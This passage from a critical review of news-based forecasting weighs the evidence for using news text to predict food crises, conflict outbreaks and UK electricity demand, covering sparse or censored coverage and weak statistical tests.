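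In the later article *Reading between the lines*, Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues describe plans for weekly forecasts in 78 countries, with support from Google.org. They say their method is 46 percent more accurate than existing systems. That figure matches the increase in crisis outbreaks caught, from 1,145 with their own traditional model to 1,677 with the new method.

### Countries with little or censored coverage

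A topic share is unreliable when a country gets little coverage. In Mueller and Rauh's data, the monthly word count for a country ranged from 5 to more than 1.2 million. The problem is worse for districts. If only two articles mention a district in a month and one of them mentions drought, the drought share is 50 percent.

Balashankar and colleagues found that forecasts were substantially more accurate where there was more news. To simulate a loss of coverage, they removed the ten largest sources, which supplied 38 percent of the articles. The combined model's RMSE rose from 0.082 to 0.114, still below the 0.149 of the model without news. But censorship could reduce accuracy more than this test suggests, because a government may suppress reports of hunger while allowing other news.

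For conflict, 82 percent of the articles came from BBC Monitoring, which translates local media from more than 150 countries. Its coverage is much wider than that of American newspapers alone, but it includes government-controlled media. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say it caused no obvious failures in forecasting outbreaks after long periods of peace. However, the test might not reveal such failures, because researchers compile conflict deaths largely from news reports, and a forecast of peace will look correct if censors hide both the warning signs and the killings.

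### Electricity demand and BBC news

In *News and Load*, Bai, Camal and Michiorri (2023) forecast half-hourly electricity demand in the United Kingdom a day ahead, using about 80,000 BBC articles. They trained their model on data from June 2016 to May 2020 and tested it on the following year. The table gives the model's average RMSE in megawatts.

| Predictors | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Past demand | 2,983 |
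| Past demand, calendar and temperature | 2,801 |
| The same, plus one sentiment measure | 2,788 |
| The same, plus two news topics | 2,748 |
| The same, plus 32 headline words | 2,702 |

Adding headline words to Bai and colleagues' model without text lowered its three error measures by 3.5 percent (p = 0.04), 3.8 percent and 4.3 percent. This is weak evidence because they compared 15 groups of text features and eight further combinations on the same test year. They report larger improvements of 4, 11 and 10 percent, but these seem to be relative to the official forecasts.

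Some of the useful words may give the same information as the date. "Andy" and "Murray" were among them, and the tennis player is in the headlines most around Wimbledon each summer. The baseline already included the day of the year, though it may not have captured every seasonal pattern. It also used the observed temperature in London, which is more accurate than the forecast an operator would have. But it had no temperatures from elsewhere in the country and no cloud or wind data, which might also have been useful.

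Other words, such as "coronavirus", probably added information that the calendar and temperature data lacked. The test year ran from June 2020 to May 2021, when lockdowns changed how people used electricity. A numerical column recording the restrictions might have worked just as well. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier French study that improved demand forecasts by counting tweets containing "télétravail" (remote working), another proxy for a change not recorded in the usual data.

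The results for Northern Ireland raise more doubt about whether the words mattered. Five very different sets of text features each lowered the error by about 8 percent. One set contained only article counts for the BBC's Wales and science sections, and another was a single number measuring how much the tone varied between articles. A placebo test with articles from random dates would show whether the gain depended on the day's news. The BBC's Northern Ireland section also had articles on only 43 percent of days.

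Bai and colleagues suggest that grid operators could benefit from following such news, but their study tested only feasibility, and results from the pandemic year are weak evidence of the gain in an ordinary year. Xu and colleagues' 2025 test of weather text on the California grid was no more encouraging.
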